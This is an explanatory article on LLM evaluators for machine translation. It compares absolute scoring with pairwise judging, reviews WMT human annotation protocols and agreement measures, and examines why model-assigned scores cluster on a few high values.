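# Head-to-Head Judging and Absolute Scoring by LLM Evaluators, and the Clustering of Their Scores for Translations

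## What are the two formats, and how is an LLM evaluator itself tested?

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to judge the quality of a text. Developers use them to compare translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, mostly because human judges are slow and expensive and because these tasks have no single right answer. The evaluator works in one of two formats. In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, it gives one output at a time a number or a grade. In head-to-head judging, also called pairwise comparison, it compares two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it.

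The two formats can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of texts, partly because numeric scores tend to cluster on a few values. Researchers noticed this early in machine translation, which has an unusually long record of checking automatic evaluators against people. Most of that record comes from the yearly campaigns that WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run since 2006. Human annotators judge competing translation systems, and a companion task tests automatic evaluators against those judgements.

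### One sentence, two translations

Take the German sentence "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus" and two English versions of it. Translation A is "The contract expires at the end of March". Translation B is "The contract expires in early March", which gets the date wrong.

For absolute scoring, the evaluator receives a separate prompt for each translation. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, used prompts of this kind for GEMBA, an early LLM evaluator for translation. Their best-known template names the two languages, supplies the source and the translation, and requests a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Suppose the evaluator gives A a 95 and B a 70. Neither score depends on the other translation, and the researcher subtracts one from the other afterwards to compare them.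 If both scores were 95, the translations would tie, and the researcher could not tell from the scores alone whether the model had missed the wrong date or had given it no weight.

In head-to-head judging, the model receives the source and both translations in one prompt and chooses A, B or tie. The reply "A" doesn't show how much better A is, or whether either translation is good. Another known problem is position bias, in which a model favours an output because of its place in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, therefore ran every comparison twice, once in each order.

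In a hybrid of the two formats, the evaluator sees both translations in one prompt and gives each a score, say 95 and 60. Wang and colleagues call this pairwise scoring, and use "pairwise ranking" for choosing a winner without scores. They suggest that the individual scores can serve as an intermediate reasoning step toward a comparison. Results that a paper describes as "pairwise" may come from either method.

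The formats also differ in how many prompts they need. Scoring ten systems' translations of one sentence takes ten prompts, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders.

### Segments, systems and references

A segment is one translated unit of text, and a system is the model that produced a set of segments. GEMBA scores each segment on its own and averages those scores to get the system's score. In WMT data up to 2024, a segment was a single sentence, but the rules for the score-prediction task in WMT (2026) define segments as longer units of several sentences.

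Some evaluators also receive a human reference, a translation by a person that serves as a model answer. Judging from the source and the translation alone is called quality estimation. GEMBA can do either, because the reference line in its template is optional. In Kocmi and Federmann's tests with GPT-4, leaving out the reference only slightly reduced the share of system pairs that GEMBA put in the same order as human judges, from 89.8% to 87.6%. Evaluation without references has since become more important, because WMT no longer has a new human translation for every language pair. The 2026 references are machine output that people have corrected or software has selected.

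### Where the gold labels come from

Researchers test an LLM evaluator by comparing its judgements with human judgements, called gold labels. In translation, nearly all gold labels come from three protocols.

In direct assessment (DA), the human counterpart of the GEMBA prompt, an annotator rates one translation at a time by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Annotators use the slider differently, some more harshly than others, so organisers usually rescale each person's scores by that person's own average and spread. Single scores remain noisy, so Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, averaged fifteen assessments of each translation to get a dependable segment score.

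Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. The annotator, usually a professional translator, highlights every error and labels it with a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that WMT adopted: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's penalty ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25. In the example, A scores 0 and B scores 5 for "early". The weight of 5 is a convention, but Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 5 best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

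Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two. The annotator marks error spans as minor or major, without assigning error categories, and then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. For B, the annotator might mark one major span and give a score of 60.

These protocols differ in how often they produce ties. MQM penalties are mostly small whole numbers, so translations often receive the same score. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment in WMT's 2022 English–German data had equal MQM scores, and that in 40% of pairs both translations were free of errors. A tie is therefore the right answer for a large share of comparisons.

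### Measuring agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. If annotators give three translations 60, 70 and 80 and the evaluator gives them 80, 85 and 90, the correlation is 1, even though the evaluator scores every translation too high and its scores span 10 points instead of 20.

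An LLM evaluator can also achieve a high correlation yet fail at the task most users care about, picking the better of two translations. The invented scores below are for an easy sentence and a hard one, each translated by systems A and B.

| Translation | Human score | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, system A | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Easy sentence, system B | 90 | 95 | 95 |
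| Hard sentence, system A | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Hard sentence, system B | 40 | 50 | 45 |

Evaluator 1 has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the human scores but picks the wrong translation for both sentences. Evaluator 2 has a higher correlation, 0.99, but cannot tell apart the two translations of either sentence. Both evaluators' scores reflect that one sentence is harder to translate than the other, and that difference is large enough to outweigh the five- or ten-point gaps between translations A and B in the correlation.

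One remedy is pairwise difference Pearson, which Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) introduced in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. It correlates human and evaluator score differences between translations of the same segment, so evaluators get no credit for recognizing which segments are difficult. In the table, the human differences (A minus B) are +5 and +10, while Evaluator 1's are both −5 and Evaluator 2's are both zero. WMT made this its official segment-level measure in 2026, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models.

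Kendall's tau counts pairs of translations and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the humans rank its two translations in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. With all four translations pooled, Evaluator 1 has four concordant pairs and two discordant ones, so its tau is 0.33. If only translations of the same sentence are paired, its tau is −1. Grouping by sentence tests how well the evaluator ranks translations of the same sentence, which is also the task in head-to-head judging.

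Ties complicate tau, and the WMT metrics tasks changed how they handled ties several times. Suppose human annotators give three translations 90, 80 and 70, and the evaluator gives them 95, 95 and 80. Two pairs are concordant, and the third is tied only in the evaluator's scores. In the formulas below, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, E is the number tied only in the evaluator's scores, H the number tied only in the human scores, and B the number tied in both.

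| Measure | Formula | Result here | Use at WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, 2010 version | (C − D − E) / (C + D + E) | 0.33 | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| Tau, 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | 1.00 | 2013 |
| Tau, 2014 version | (C − D) / (C + D + E) | 0.67 | 2014–2016 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + E)) | 0.82 | 2021–2022 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | (C + B) / (C + D + E + H + B) | 0.67 | from 2023 |

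So the same three scores get anything from 0.33 to 1. No version of tau gives credit when a metric and the humans both tie a pair. Deutsch and colleagues illustrated the problem with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie and swaps only the last two translations, which is one mistake in fifteen pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it misses all six tied pairs. Tau-b rates the two metrics about equally (0.78 and 0.77), and the three older WMT versions give the second a perfect score. Pairwise accuracy with ties, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed, gives the first metric 0.93 and the second 0.60.

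The way WMT averaged tau-b across sentences also had a loophole. When an evaluator gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is zero divided by zero, and in practice WMT dropped that sentence from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding the scores of Metric-X, a trained metric, into a few coarse buckets raised its correlation by a wide margin, because hard sentences were dropped. Results from those years for any evaluator with clustered scores therefore need some caution.

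Their accuracy measure has its own bias against metrics whose finely graded scores almost never tie, so they added a step called tie calibration, which introduces ties into such scores before the comparison. As a baseline, an evaluator that gave every translation the same score would be counted as right on 53% of pairs in the English–German data above.

A head-to-head evaluator gives no scores to correlate, so researchers count how often its verdict matches the human one. On test sets where people had a clear preference, Wang and colleagues award 1 point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong winner, so an evaluator that always answers "tie" would get 50%. They apply the same rule to absolute scoring by subtracting one score from the other, which lets them compare the two formats.

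System-level accuracy is the share of system pairs that the evaluator orders as the humans do. If three systems have human averages of 84, 80 and 75 and evaluator averages of 91, 92 and 88, the evaluator reverses the first pair and gets the other two right, for an accuracy of 67%. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties hardly matter at this level, since averages over many segments are rarely equal. This measure counts a tiny difference between two systems as heavily as a large one. A refinement, soft pairwise accuracy, takes into account how statistically certain each difference is, in both the human scores and the evaluator's.

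No evaluator should be expected to reach 100% on any of these measures, because human annotators disagree with each other. For *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three expert linguists annotated 300 English segments, each with two Russian translations. On average, one expert matched the other two on which translation was better in 75.3% of cases. The ordinary WMT annotations of the same texts matched the experts in only 42.7% of cases. The WMT annotators had found 12% of the errors that the experts marked, so many of their pairs probably ended in ties. An evaluator's low agreement with WMT labels may therefore be partly due to the poor quality of the labels.

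### Human evaluation at WMT since 2006

The choice between scoring and comparing is older than LLM evaluators. For twenty years, WMT has switched between asking human judges to score translations and asking them to compare translations.

The first WMT campaign, in 2006, had annotators rate adequacy (how well the translation kept the meaning) and fluency on five-point scales. Ranking soon replaced these ratings. Annotators agreed better with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, when they ranked outputs than when they scored them, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). Ranking also suited WMT's aim of identifying the best system, which requires no meaningful absolute score, as *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) notes.

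Relative ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016. An annotator saw a source sentence, a reference and up to five outputs, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking five outputs yields ten pairwise judgements. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports 569,287 such judgements from 150 annotator accounts, which a rating algorithm called TrueSkill turned into a league table. The method's main limit, which the paper also states, is that the judgements show only relative ability, not absolute quality, so a system could win every comparison and still be poor.

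That year WMT tried out direct assessment in parallel, and the two methods' results correlated highly in every language pair (WMT, 2016). Direct assessment became official in 2017, partly because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Bojar and colleagues add that the on-screen comparison had been unfair to some systems, whose scores suffered if their outputs often appeared beside very good ones. Showing one translation at a time prevented this. The new format also let people who spoke only the target language evaluate translations, by comparing the output with a reference.

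Some comparison remained after the change. For five language pairs in 2017, there were too few assessments per translation to give reliable segment scores, so the organisers converted the scores back into better-or-worse verdicts and kept only pairs of translations more than 25 points apart on the 100-point scale. They considered a 20-point difference too small to trust. For English–Czech, this discarded about half of the 67,404 pairs.

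Direct assessment became less reliable as translation systems improved. Freitag and colleagues took ten of the translations in WMT's 2020 English–German evaluation, three of them by humans, and had professional translators mark errors under MQM. WMT's scores had ranked one of the human translations last, but MQM ranked all three highest. Professionals who used a plain 0-to-6 scale also ranked the human translations highest, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. The raters' expertise therefore seems to explain much of the difference, with error marking widening the gap between human and machine translations. WMT soon adopted MQM as the gold standard for its metrics task.

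MQM is expensive because it needs trained experts. ESA keeps the error marking but drops the error categories. *Error Span Annotation (2024)* reports that ESA was 32% faster than MQM, with higher agreement between annotators. WMT adopted ESA for its main translation task in 2024, as Zouhar (2024) and the other organisers describe.

Comparison returned in 2026 with contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. This makes it a human version of the hybrid format. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested it with professional translators on English–Japanese. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between annotators fell from 20 points to 17. An output did score lower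 when a stronger one was next to it, which was the old worry about comparison, but the effect was very small.

However, the "absolute" scores changed with the format. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when its translations appeared alone and 68.7 when they appeared in pairs, although the ranking of the ten systems barely changed. WMT nonetheless chose the three-translation version for its 2026 campaign. The resulting release contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026), and the newest LLM evaluators for translation are now tested against these labels.

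## What scores do LLM evaluators give translations, and why do they cluster?

The 2023 GEMBA paper is still the most detailed record of the scores an LLM evaluator gives translations. Kocmi and Federmann used GPT-4 to score about 106,000 segments from WMT's 2022 metrics data, in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, and published how often it gave each score.

Their prompt specifies a "continuous scale from 0 to 100" and ends with the word "Score:", so the model continues the text with a number. GPT-4 answered 95 for more than half of the segments, although the scale also allowed scores such as 83 or 91. The table also covers a second prompt, GEMBA-SQM, which describes points in the middle of the scale as well as its two ends.

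| GPT-4's score | Main prompt, with reference | Main prompt, no reference | SQM prompt, with reference | SQM prompt, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| 98 or 99 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 95 | 53.3% | 60.6% | 44.6% | 49.4% |
| 90 | 21.3% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 14.5% |
| 85 | 4.4% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 80 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| 70 or 75 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
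| 60 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Below 60 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

According to the paper's text, 80, 95 and 100 are the most common scores with a reference and make up over three-quarters of the total, but in the paper's table they make up only 68%. The scores 90, 95 and 100 make up 83%, so "80" is probably a typo for "90".

### How often do two scores tie?

These shares are enough to work out how often two scores would tie by chance. If an evaluator gives a certain score to a share p of all translations, two translations drawn at random both get that score with probability p × p. Adding up the squares for every score gives the total chance of a tie:

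- With a reference: 0.533² + 0.213² + 0.086² + 0.063² + … ≈ 0.34
- Without a reference: 0.606² + 0.141² + 0.130² + 0.045² + … ≈ 0.41

So about 34% of random pairs would tie when GPT-4 scores with a reference, and 41% when it scores without one. If GPT-4 had used all 21 multiples of five equally often, just under 5% would tie.

Random pairs mostly come from different sentences, though. Two translations of the same sentence probably tie more often, because the source is equally difficult for both, and good systems often translate an easy sentence almost identically. As an extreme case, suppose half the sentences are easy and their translations all get 95, while the other half are hard and their translations all get 90. Random pairs then tie 50% of the time, but two translations of the same sentence always tie.

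Kocmi and Federmann suspected that ties were hurting GEMBA's results on single segments. GEMBA's Kendall's tau was 0.36 for English–German, the same as for MetricX XXL, the best trained metric of that year, but it trailed MetricX XXL on English–Russian (0.36 against 0.42) and Chinese–English (0.38 against 0.43). The same scores, averaged over whole test sets, ranked systems better than any other metric did.

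### Four separate defects

"The scores cluster" can describe several patterns, which cause different problems. In the invented example below, human annotators give five translations evenly spaced scores, and each evaluator has one main defect.

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Evaluator with concentration | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
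| Evaluator with one-sidedness | 20 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Evaluator with compression | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Evaluator with coarse steps | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Concentration means that most scores fall on a few values. One-sidedness means that scores crowd toward one end of the scale, usually the top for translations. Compression means that the scores cover a narrower range than the quality of the translations does. Coarse steps mean that the evaluator skips intermediate values, as if rounding.

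Concentration and coarse steps create ties, and no later arithmetic can recover which of two tied translations was better. One-sidedness and compression preserve the order, at least in this simple example, but they cause problems for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as sending every translation below 70 to a human translator. They also make the order more fragile, because a random change of five points could reverse two neighbours on the compressed scale but not on the human one.

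GPT-4's scores clearly show three of the four patterns. With the main prompt and a reference, 83% fall on three values, 95% are at 80 or above, and almost 99% are multiples of five. Compression is harder to establish from the scores alone, because showing it requires translations whose quality is known from another source.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored 3,000 English translations of Pali Buddhist texts with the GEMBA prompt, without a reference. In a separate step, the same models were shown a published human translation and labelled each item as valid or as containing a minor or major error. Valid translations had an average score of 95.2, those with a minor error 87.0, and those with a major error 69.3. A major error is one that materially changes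 the meaning, for instance by reversing a negation or leaving out essential content. On the ESA scale that WMT annotators use, a translation with major mistakes belongs at 66 or below, so the average for major errors is a little too high. The three groups are in the right order, but their averages all fall in the top third of the scale.

### When is a high cluster a bias?

Many high scores may reflect good translations rather than a fault in the evaluator. Kocmi and Federmann make this point about their own table, since the 2022 systems were strong. Human scores are also skewed toward the high end, since annotators found no errors in many of that year's English–German translations.

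Later data may be even more lopsided. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports segment-level results for WMT's 2024 English–Spanish data. BLEU (an old metric that counts overlapping words), DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all have a pairwise accuracy of 68.0%. Evaluators this different are unlikely to match so closely by chance. Probably 68% of the pairs were tied in the human scores, and the measure's calibration step got the highest accuracy by turning every pair into a tie.

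An evaluator has a score-distribution bias, which some papers call numerical bias, if it overuses certain scores whatever the input. The test is whether the distribution of its scores follows that of human scores. If humans rate one set of translations around 90 and another around 60, an evaluator that gives 95 to most of the first set may be right, but one that gives 95 to most of both sets is biased.

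Some evaluators' scores do vary with translation quality. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open-weight models rate texts from 1 to 5. Human reference translations averaged above 4.5, while scores for real system output were more spread out. The study also included machine translations into and out of African languages, and their quality varied a lot by language. Language explained about 33% of the variance in translation scores with these translations included and 3% without them.

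However, the same study shows that scores can change when the texts stay the same. Across its tasks, writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. The effect on GPT-4 was milder, but without a reference, switching to the SQM prompt still raised its share of perfect scores from 14% to 23% on the same translations. The evaluator and the prompt therefore account for at least part of the distribution.

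The clearest mismatch with human scores is for translations into Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four models from 2025 and 2026 on WMT's 2025 data, using a prompt adapted from the guidelines for human annotators. About 60% of the English–Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The guidelines call for a score of 0 in such cases, and human annotators consistently gave 0. The models consistently gave high scores, although their prompt contained the same instruction. The humans agreed almost perfectly with each other (above 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while agreement between models and humans was below zero. The models' cluster of high scores was plainly wrong, but it may reflect difficulty telling varieties of Arabic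 apart more than a habit of giving high numbers, since the translations were otherwise accurate.

Evaluators' scores can also differ from human scores in the other direction, with fewer translations rated perfect. Zhan and colleagues had reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, mark translation errors under MQM. The models marked errors in many translations that human annotators had found free of errors, so their scores lacked the tall peak at "perfect" seen in the human scores. After the models were trained on about 12,000 examples that imitated human annotation, the distribution of their scores came closer to the human one, particularly for error-free translations, and their agreement with humans improved.

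Almaghout and colleagues also found that LLMs and humans often disagree about which translations are perfect. They measured agreement on which segments had no errors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious matches. On the 2025 data, two humans reached 0.47 with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.37 with the humans, Qwen3.5 0.29, GPT-OSS 0.25 and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 0.05. Some LLM evaluators are too strict with translations that humans consider flawless, giving too few of them perfect scores, and too generous with translations that humans reject.

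### Before and after alignment tuning

In *TMU-HIT's Submission for the WMT24 Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2024), Sato, Nakajima and colleagues treated GEMBA's frequent scores of 95 as a practical problem. They connected these scores to a finding by Enomoto and colleagues, who had used an LLM to predict how complex a word is and saw certain numbers recur regardless of the word. To reduce the effect, Sato's team had GPT-4o mini score each translation 20 times and averaged the results.

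A newly trained language model, or base model, only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant with alignment tuning, which includes instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers, and usually preference tuning, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Earlier research had found that alignment tuning makes a model's output less varied. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspected that it also makes a model's scores less varied, which would explain why they cluster.

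They compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) before and after tuning. The translations came from WMT's 2020 quality estimation task, with 1,000 segments in each of seven language pairs and human direct assessment scores for comparison. They prompted each model ten times per translation for a score from 0 to 9, dropped replies that weren't numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale, and averaged the resulting scores.

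After tuning, the models' scores clustered around 8. The human distributions differed between language pairs, but the tuned models' distributions had very similar shapes. The researchers measured the clustering with kurtosis.

#### What kurtosis measures

Kurtosis describes how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare values far from the mean. The version in this study, called excess kurtosis, is

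excess kurtosis = [average of (score − mean)⁴] / [average of (score − mean)²]² − 3

Subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of a normal distribution to 0. A distribution with a tall, narrow peak and a few distant outliers has a high positive value, and a flat one has a negative value. Sato and colleagues chose kurtosis over variance because they wanted to detect scores piling up on particular values, whereas variance measures overall spread.

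It detects clustering at one value but can miss clustering at two. Each of the invented examples below contains 100 scores, and the last column is the same sum of squared shares as before.

| Scores | Excess kurtosis | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of each score from 0 to 9 | −1.2 | 10% |
| 50 eights and 50 nines | −2.0 | 50% |
| 80 eights, 10 sevens and 10 nines | 2.0 | 66% |
| 98 eights, one seven and one nine | 47.0 | 96% |

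In the second row, every score is half a point from the mean of 8.5. The average fourth power of these deviations and the squared variance are both 0.0625, so their ratio is 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. By this measure, an evaluator that uses only two scores equally often looks less clustered than one that uses the whole scale evenly.

Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers. GPT-4's scores with a reference have an excess kurtosis of roughly 22, and most of that comes from the 0.9% of scores at 40 or below, not from the peak at 95. The chance that two scores tie would measure concentration more directly.

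#### What changed for translation

With four models and seven language pairs, the study has 28 before-and-after comparisons for translation. Kurtosis rose in 15 of them, barely more than half. Correlation with human scores rose in 24. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Language pairs where kurtosis rose | English–German kurtosis, before → after | Language pairs where correlation rose | English–German correlation, before → after |
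|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7 of 7 | 0.27 → 128.17 | 3 of 7 | 0.33 → 0.08 |
| Mistral | 5 of 7 | 0.41 → 52.92 | 7 of 7 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2 of 7 | 2.53 → 21.05 | 7 of 7 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 | 1 of 7 | 0.53 → 21.05 or 4.21 | 7 of 7 | 0.33 → 0.38 |

Qwen's English–German kurtosis rises after tuning to 21.05 in the main results, but to 4.21 in two later tables. The 21.05 looks like a copying error, since it is also Llama's value one line above.

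Tuning lowered Gemma's correlation with human scores in four language pairs, the same four where its kurtosis after tuning was highest. For Llama and Qwen, tuning usually lowered kurtosis and always improved correlation. The paper's general conclusion that alignment tuning increases the bias therefore depends heavily on Gemma, Mistral and the English–German data.

The measure may miss some clusters, though. On Romanian–English, Llama's kurtosis fell from 0.56 to −1.45, below the value for a flat distribution, which suggests that the scores had split into two groups. Yet Llama's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77. If the two groups roughly matched good and bad translations, this clustering was useful.

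A fairer test is whether tuning moved the shape of the scores closer to that of the human scores. In 21 of the 28 comparisons, the kurtosis was further from that of the human scores after tuning, though often only slightly. This supports the hypothesis better than the 15 rises do.

The results are more uniform for grammatical error correction, where the evaluator rates a corrected sentence. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons (four models on one English and two Japanese datasets). Correlation rose in eight comparisons and fell in four, three of which used Llama.

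#### Does clustering make an evaluator less accurate?

Sato and colleagues also found that evaluators whose scores had higher kurtosis tended to be less accurate. The correlation between kurtosis and accuracy was −0.60 in both tasks, and for translation it stays close to that without the two most extreme cases, Gemma and Mistral on English–German. The researchers suggest that users without human scores could choose an evaluator by its kurtosis.

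That advice needs caution, because some language pairs are harder for every evaluator. Before tuning, when there was little clustering, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all had a correlation of 0.33 on English–German, but 0.49, 0.57 and 0.74 respectively on Romanian–English. The English–German human scores were also the most sharply peaked of the seven sets. If most translations are about equally good, their scores should cluster, and the small differences between them are hard to judge. Some of the link between kurtosis and accuracy therefore probably comes from the data rather than a fault in the evaluator.

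### Which explanation fits best?

Alignment tuning is the only proposed cause that anyone in this literature has tested by comparing the same models with and without it. But the base models weaken the comparison because they follow instructions poorly, and the researchers suggest that these models' varied scores may be close to random. Averages of ten random numbers also tend to fall near the middle of the range and form a bell curve with a kurtosis near 0, which is about where most of the base models were. So the lack of bias before tuning may partly be noise, which tuning may have replaced with real but overly uniform judgement. This would also explain why correlation with humans usually improved after tuning.

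The experiment also doesn't show which part of tuning is responsible. The models' developers don't disclose all of their tuning data and methods, so the researchers couldn't separate instruction tuning from preference tuning. The tuned models' scores clustered less on Nepali–English and Sinhala–English, and the researchers suggest that tuning data contains little of these two languages. That is plausible, but the translations from Nepali and Sinhala may also have varied more in quality.

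The scores may also cluster because models favor round numbers. People tend to rate things in fives and tens, and a model trained on human text would presumably learn to do the same. This fits GPT-4's scores very well, since it gave multiples of five even though the prompt specified a continuous scale. But it doesn't explain why 95 was so much more common than 85, which is just as round, or why scores pile up around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, where every answer is a single digit.

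Fluent input may add to the clustering. Sato and colleagues counted how many of a model's ten scores for each English–German translation matched the score that model gave most often overall. They compared this count with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which is low for fluent text. Lower perplexity correlated with more matches for Qwen (−0.31), Llama (−0.21) and Mistral (−0.19), but not for Gemma (0.00), which had the strongest clustering. Even for Qwen, perplexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Fluent translations are also often good, so a model may be right to give them its usual high score.

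A more basic explanation is that language models generate scores as text, which is a different task from predicting a number from data (regression). Kocmi and Federmann already wondered whether scoring was unnatural for a language model, and tried star ratings and verbal labels as alternatives. Cui (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, argues the point more strongly, and takes repeated whole-number scores as a sign of memorised patterns.

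Cui's evidence is indirect. The model translates the source itself instead of giving a score, and a second program measures how similar its translation is to the one being tested. This raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.33 to 0.56 for Gemma-7B on Nepali–English, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.23 for OpenChat 3.5 on Estonian–English. The method often beats direct scoring in these tests, but that doesn't show that memorisation causes the clusters.

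*MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a paper on translating classical languages, provides better evidence that models don't calculate their scores. GPT-4o mini marked the errors in each translation and also gave a score under a stated penalty scheme. The researchers then calculated a second score by applying the scheme to the errors the model had marked. The two scores disagreed for 96.4% of translations, by 16 points on average. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap but didn't close it, and the scores with and without examples had a correlation of only 0.47. The model seems to guess a suitable score separately from marking the errors.

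This can't fully explain the clustering, because base models generate text in the same way and clustered much less in the 2026 experiment. The explanations fit together reasonably well if each covers a different part of the pattern. The score is generated text, so it can be inconsistent with the errors the model has found. A tendency toward round numbers would explain the coarse steps, and tuning would explain the strong preference for one "safe" answer. Some scores would be near the top anyway because some translations are good. How much each factor contributes is unknown. The pattern first drew attention in GPT-4, but no one outside OpenAI can compare that model before and after tuning.

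### What is known about newer models

Few researchers have published full distributions of the scores that models from 2025 and 2026 give translations. Most papers report only averages or correlations, which don't show how many distinct scores a model gives or how often translations tie.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave high scores to 500 machine-translated English–Spanish documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, their averages were 4.65 and 4.69 for meaning, and 4.53 and 4.51 for fluency. In a similar check of translated test questions, one average from GPT-5.4 reached 4.97, so at least 97% of the scores were 5 if the judge used only whole numbers. Without human ratings of the same texts, nobody can tell whether the translations were nearly all excellent or the judge failed to separate better ones from worse ones.

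*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had to work around the same problem. Its judges rate "round trips", in which a model translates a text into another language and back, and most of these score near the top of a five-point scale. To compare the judges with human linguists, the researchers drew equal numbers of round trips from four score bands, because a random sample would have been mostly near-perfect ones. This is a sensible way to test the whole scale, but agreement on such a sample will look better than agreement on everyday output, where the differences are smaller.

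Metzger's Pali study is the closest comparison with GEMBA because it used nearly the same prompt. Weighting its three group averages by size gives an overall average of 92.5, compared with about 91 for GPT-4 with a reference in 2023. Only 4.5% of the translations received a score of 60 or below from at least one of the three judges, even though the sample deliberately included many risky ones. The languages and translation systems differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that newer models use much more of the scale.

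The judges can still distinguish better translations from worse ones within the part of the scale they use. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations by hand. When a translation with a major error was randomly paired with one without, the three judges' average score was lower for the one with the major error 92% of the time. Averaging three judges' scores breaks many ties, so this is weaker evidence about any single judge.

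A single newer model can also track human ratings closely. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave ESA-style ratings to translations in five languages that native speakers also rated. The correlation was above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, compared with the 0.48 that the paper cites as typical between two human ESA annotators. The correlations would not be this high if the model had given nearly every translation the same score regardless of quality.

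## Do other generation tasks show the same pattern?

Scores for summaries cluster much as scores for translations do. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 100. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset of 100 articles with 16 automatic summaries each, which experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

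Across 64,000 predictions, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92, with smaller peaks at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60. The researchers point out that schools also tend to ignore that range when grading.

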